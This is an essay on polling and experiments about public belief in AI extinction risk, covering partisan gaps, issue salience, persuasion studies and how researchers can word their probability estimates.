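YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. An Economist poll of 18–21 September, described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

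The Blaze nonetheless describes the two sides as close, because 17 per cent on each side chose "almost certainly" in the Politico poll. Most people on both sides saw at least a moderate risk, but the share was 72 per cent on the left and 61 per cent on the right. If the gap keeps growing, voters may come to see a high p(doom) as a sign of party loyalty, much as some insiders already see it as a sign of belonging to the AI safety community.

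Believing in the danger doesn't make people treat it as urgent. In The Argument's poll, 25 per cent of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their two most important issues, and only about 2 per cent thought it likely and did. So about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction (2 of 27) named AI, hardly more than the 6 per cent of all voters who did.

Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. That seems plausible, but many people who tick "likely" may also not believe it the way they believe their rent is due. Some may also think politicians can't do anything about it. The poll took place before Coxon resigned, so the share who consider AI a top issue may have risen since.

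People worry more about familiar harms. In YouGov's spring poll, 63 per cent were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45 per cent about AI replacing jobs, compared with 18 per cent about the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about autonomous AI agents doing it (33 per cent), and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same ranking in a poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. When a researcher gives a probability of catastrophe from misalignment, much of her audience may therefore think of people using AI to do harm rather than AI acting on its own.

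People also hear the figures from sources they distrust. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Listeners may suspect an executive of hiding something if he says the risk is low, or of trying to sell something if he says it is high.

Most people want AI development to slow down, but far fewer want to end it. CBS News found that very few wanted to stop AI completely. In a Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent preferred to slow down, while 30 per cent chose a temporary stop until the safety of powerful systems could be evaluated. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (8 October 2026) reports a later poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which eight in ten wanted humans to keep control of AI.

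These opinions do not depend entirely on fear of extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, while 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, so at least 13 per cent of Americans support the standards without having said they were concerned about survival. Campaigners for the standards may not need to win an argument about p(doom) first.

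### Experiments on changing people's minds

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a rare attempt to measure how a warning about AI risk affects the people who hear it, which polls can't show. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard Nate Soares speak for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

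Eighty-nine attendees completed the same optional, anonymous survey before and after. They chose one of seven bands for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. The mean rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, because 54 of the 89 didn't change their answer. Of the others, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

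| How much they had heard about the risk before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The pattern makes sense, because arguments should move people more if they haven't heard them before. But the 60 per cent in the first row is only nine people, and the fall among the experts comes from two of them. The people who came were already far more worried than the public or AI researchers, so their reactions may not be typical even of newcomers.

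The study also had no control group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which the speaker and the moderator wrote together, acknowledges that attendees may have felt some pressure to report a higher number after an hour in a room with the author. The 40 people who answered only the first survey could have been less impressed than those who stayed to answer the second. Pressure and missing answers probably don't account for all 29 increases, but nobody knows whether the effect lasted to the next day. Attendees also had to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, so their answers are not predictions of what will happen.

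The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate also rose, from 17 to 28 per cent, and the increase was largest among people who had known little about the subject. An hour of good discussion gave them new information, so some increase is reasonable. But nothing they heard would resolve the disagreement among specialists, so any newcomer who left feeling sure of the answer was probably too confident.

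Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, compared four ways of making the case in a pilot with 100 Americans, including 20 friends and relatives. Each participant read one short text. The first reported experts' worries, including a survey in which most AI researchers gave at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Another explained why AI systems may pursue goals nobody intended, a third compared superintelligence with a human adult in a child's world, and the fourth told a story about humans gradually losing control.

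After about three minutes of reading, 79 per cent of participants said they were more concerned. The story had the largest average effect of the four texts and the explanation of AI goals the smallest, but the differences were not statistically significant. Gaps this large would occur about 18 per cent of the time if all four texts worked equally well. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison, and people asked how much something has just affected them may overstate the effect to be polite. The pilot can't show whether a story persuades people better than a number, but it is a reason to run a proper experiment on the question.

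The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three much larger experiments to test whether warnings of extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes, as critics such as Shendruk suspect. The 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

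This is good evidence against the claim that individuals have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI risks. It doesn't settle whether institutions get distracted, because a Senate committee that spends a day on extinction can't spend that day on deepfakes. The experiments also didn't cover Harford's concern, which was about nuclear war and pandemics.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell by orders of magnitude when people had to answer as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage.

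Small chances are awkward to express as percentages. Someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1 per cent because it is the smallest whole number above zero. If she is asked to complete "1 in ..." instead, she may write a million. One per cent is 1 in 100, so her two answers differ by a factor of 10,000, and she may not notice that they disagree.

Most people have probably never formed a belief precise enough for either answer, and "a million" is as much a figure of speech as "1 per cent", so the lower number isn't necessarily what they really think. The finding is a strong reason to distrust any poll that reports the public's average p(doom). It could also matter for surveys of AI researchers, who answer in percentages and mostly have no training in forecasting.

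The result concerns how people answer, which is separate from how they understand a figure they hear. "10 per cent" and "1 in 10" are equally easy to say, so switching from one to the other would probably do little for Hubinger's message. Odds are more useful when a speaker thinks the chance is tiny. They would also have shown whether the journalist with a p(doom) of "maybe 0.05" meant 5 per cent or 0.05 per cent.

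### Words and ranges

If researchers called extinction "possible" or "unlikely" instead of giving a number, readers could take the same word to mean very different probabilities. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 per cent to 80 per cent.

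Kent responded with a scale that gave each phrase a numerical meaning. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, "probable" about 75, "probably not" about 30 and "almost certainly not" about 7, give or take 5. The last range includes 10 per cent, so someone using the scale to express a p(doom) of 10 per cent would say that AI will almost certainly not kill everyone. Most people would take that as a reason to stop worrying.

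The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also defines its probability phrases with numbers. "Very likely" means at least 90 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10. David Budescu and colleagues found that ordinary readers of sentences from the panel's reports took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the panel intended and "very unlikely" a higher one, even when they could consult its definitions. Readers did better when the numbers appeared next to the words in the sentence.

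An AI researcher who prefers words should write "unlikely, perhaps 1 in 10" rather than just "unlikely". Words work better for comparisons. Yann LeCun has called an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", Axios reports. The comparison makes his ranking clear without false precision, but someone who thinks nuclear war is quite likely could agree with it and still be alarmed about AI.

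A range shows uncertainty more directly, but some speakers may avoid one because they fear that people will trust them less if they admit doubt. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether this happens in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers saw figures such as the unemployment rate with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range lowered trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Trust fell more when readers saw a vaguer verbal warning that the true number might be somewhat higher or lower.

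That is only partly encouraging for anyone who wants to be honest about a p(doom), because statisticians can measure unemployment and its range is narrow. A reader who learns that unemployment is between 3.9 and 4.3 per cent still knows roughly what it is, whereas a range of 10 to 90 per cent for AI catastrophe may convince her that the speaker knows nothing. Audiences also tend to trust national statisticians more than AI executives.

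### One message in six forms

A hypothetical researcher at an AI company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI will kill most people by the end of 2036 if developers carry on as they are, and a 4 per cent chance if the law makes them demonstrate safety first. She considers anything from 2 to 30 per cent reasonable for the first case, and bases all these figures on her own judgement. She could present them to the public in several ways.

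| What she says | What listeners learn | What they don't learn | Tested on AI risk in these studies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There's a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill most people by 2036." | A figure they can compare with others | That it is a judgement, and what it assumes | Only as part of a longer text |
| "The chance is between 2 and 30 per cent." | How unsure she is | Which value she would act on | No |
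| "It's unlikely, but it could happen." | That she doesn't expect it | Whether she means 1 per cent or 30 | No |
| "There's a 1 in 10 chance." | The same as from the percentage | The same as with the percentage | Only as a way to collect estimates |
| "It's 10 per cent if developers carry on as they are, and 4 per cent if they have to show that a system is safe first." | That people can reduce the risk, and by how much | Which of the two futures she expects | No |
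| "Companies are trying to build AI much cleverer than people, and nobody knows how to make sure it does what we want." | Her reasons, which they can examine | How dangerous she thinks it is | Roughly, in the Harvard talk and the pilot with four texts |

The conditional statement is the most useful sentence for a voter or a legislator because it connects the danger to something they could do, but it makes two guesses look like a calculation. Describing the evidence avoids false precision but leaves each listener to supply a number. One listener will hear that the end is near, while another will hear that engineers have an ordinary unsolved problem.

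Combining the forms would avoid the worst faults of each. The researcher might say, "I don't think today's AI could kill most people. But if companies carry on as they are, I'd guess there's a 1 in 10 chance that a much cleverer system will do it by 2036, because nobody knows how to make such a system safe. Other experts' estimates range from almost zero to almost 100%. I think requiring proof of safety first would cut the risk by more than half."

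This takes about twenty seconds to say, and a headline writer will still want the "1 in 10". Speakers can't prevent that, but they can put the most important qualification in the same sentence as the number. Hubinger's remark about present models was in a separate post, and a journalist left out the condition when retelling Christiano's coin-flip estimate. The condition in "a 1 in 10 chance if companies carry on as they are" is harder to drop carelessly than one two sentences away from the figure.

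Little is known yet about whether any of this works on real listeners. The Harvard study and the pilot with four texts measured whether people became more worried. That matters to a campaigner, but for clear communication it matters more whether listeners can say afterwards what the speaker believes. Researchers could show each of the six statements, and the combined one, to 500 randomly chosen people and then ask what probability the speaker had in mind, whether she was talking about present systems, how sure she was and whether anything could reduce the danger. The best version would be the one that led the most people to answer correctly, even if it frightened them less.
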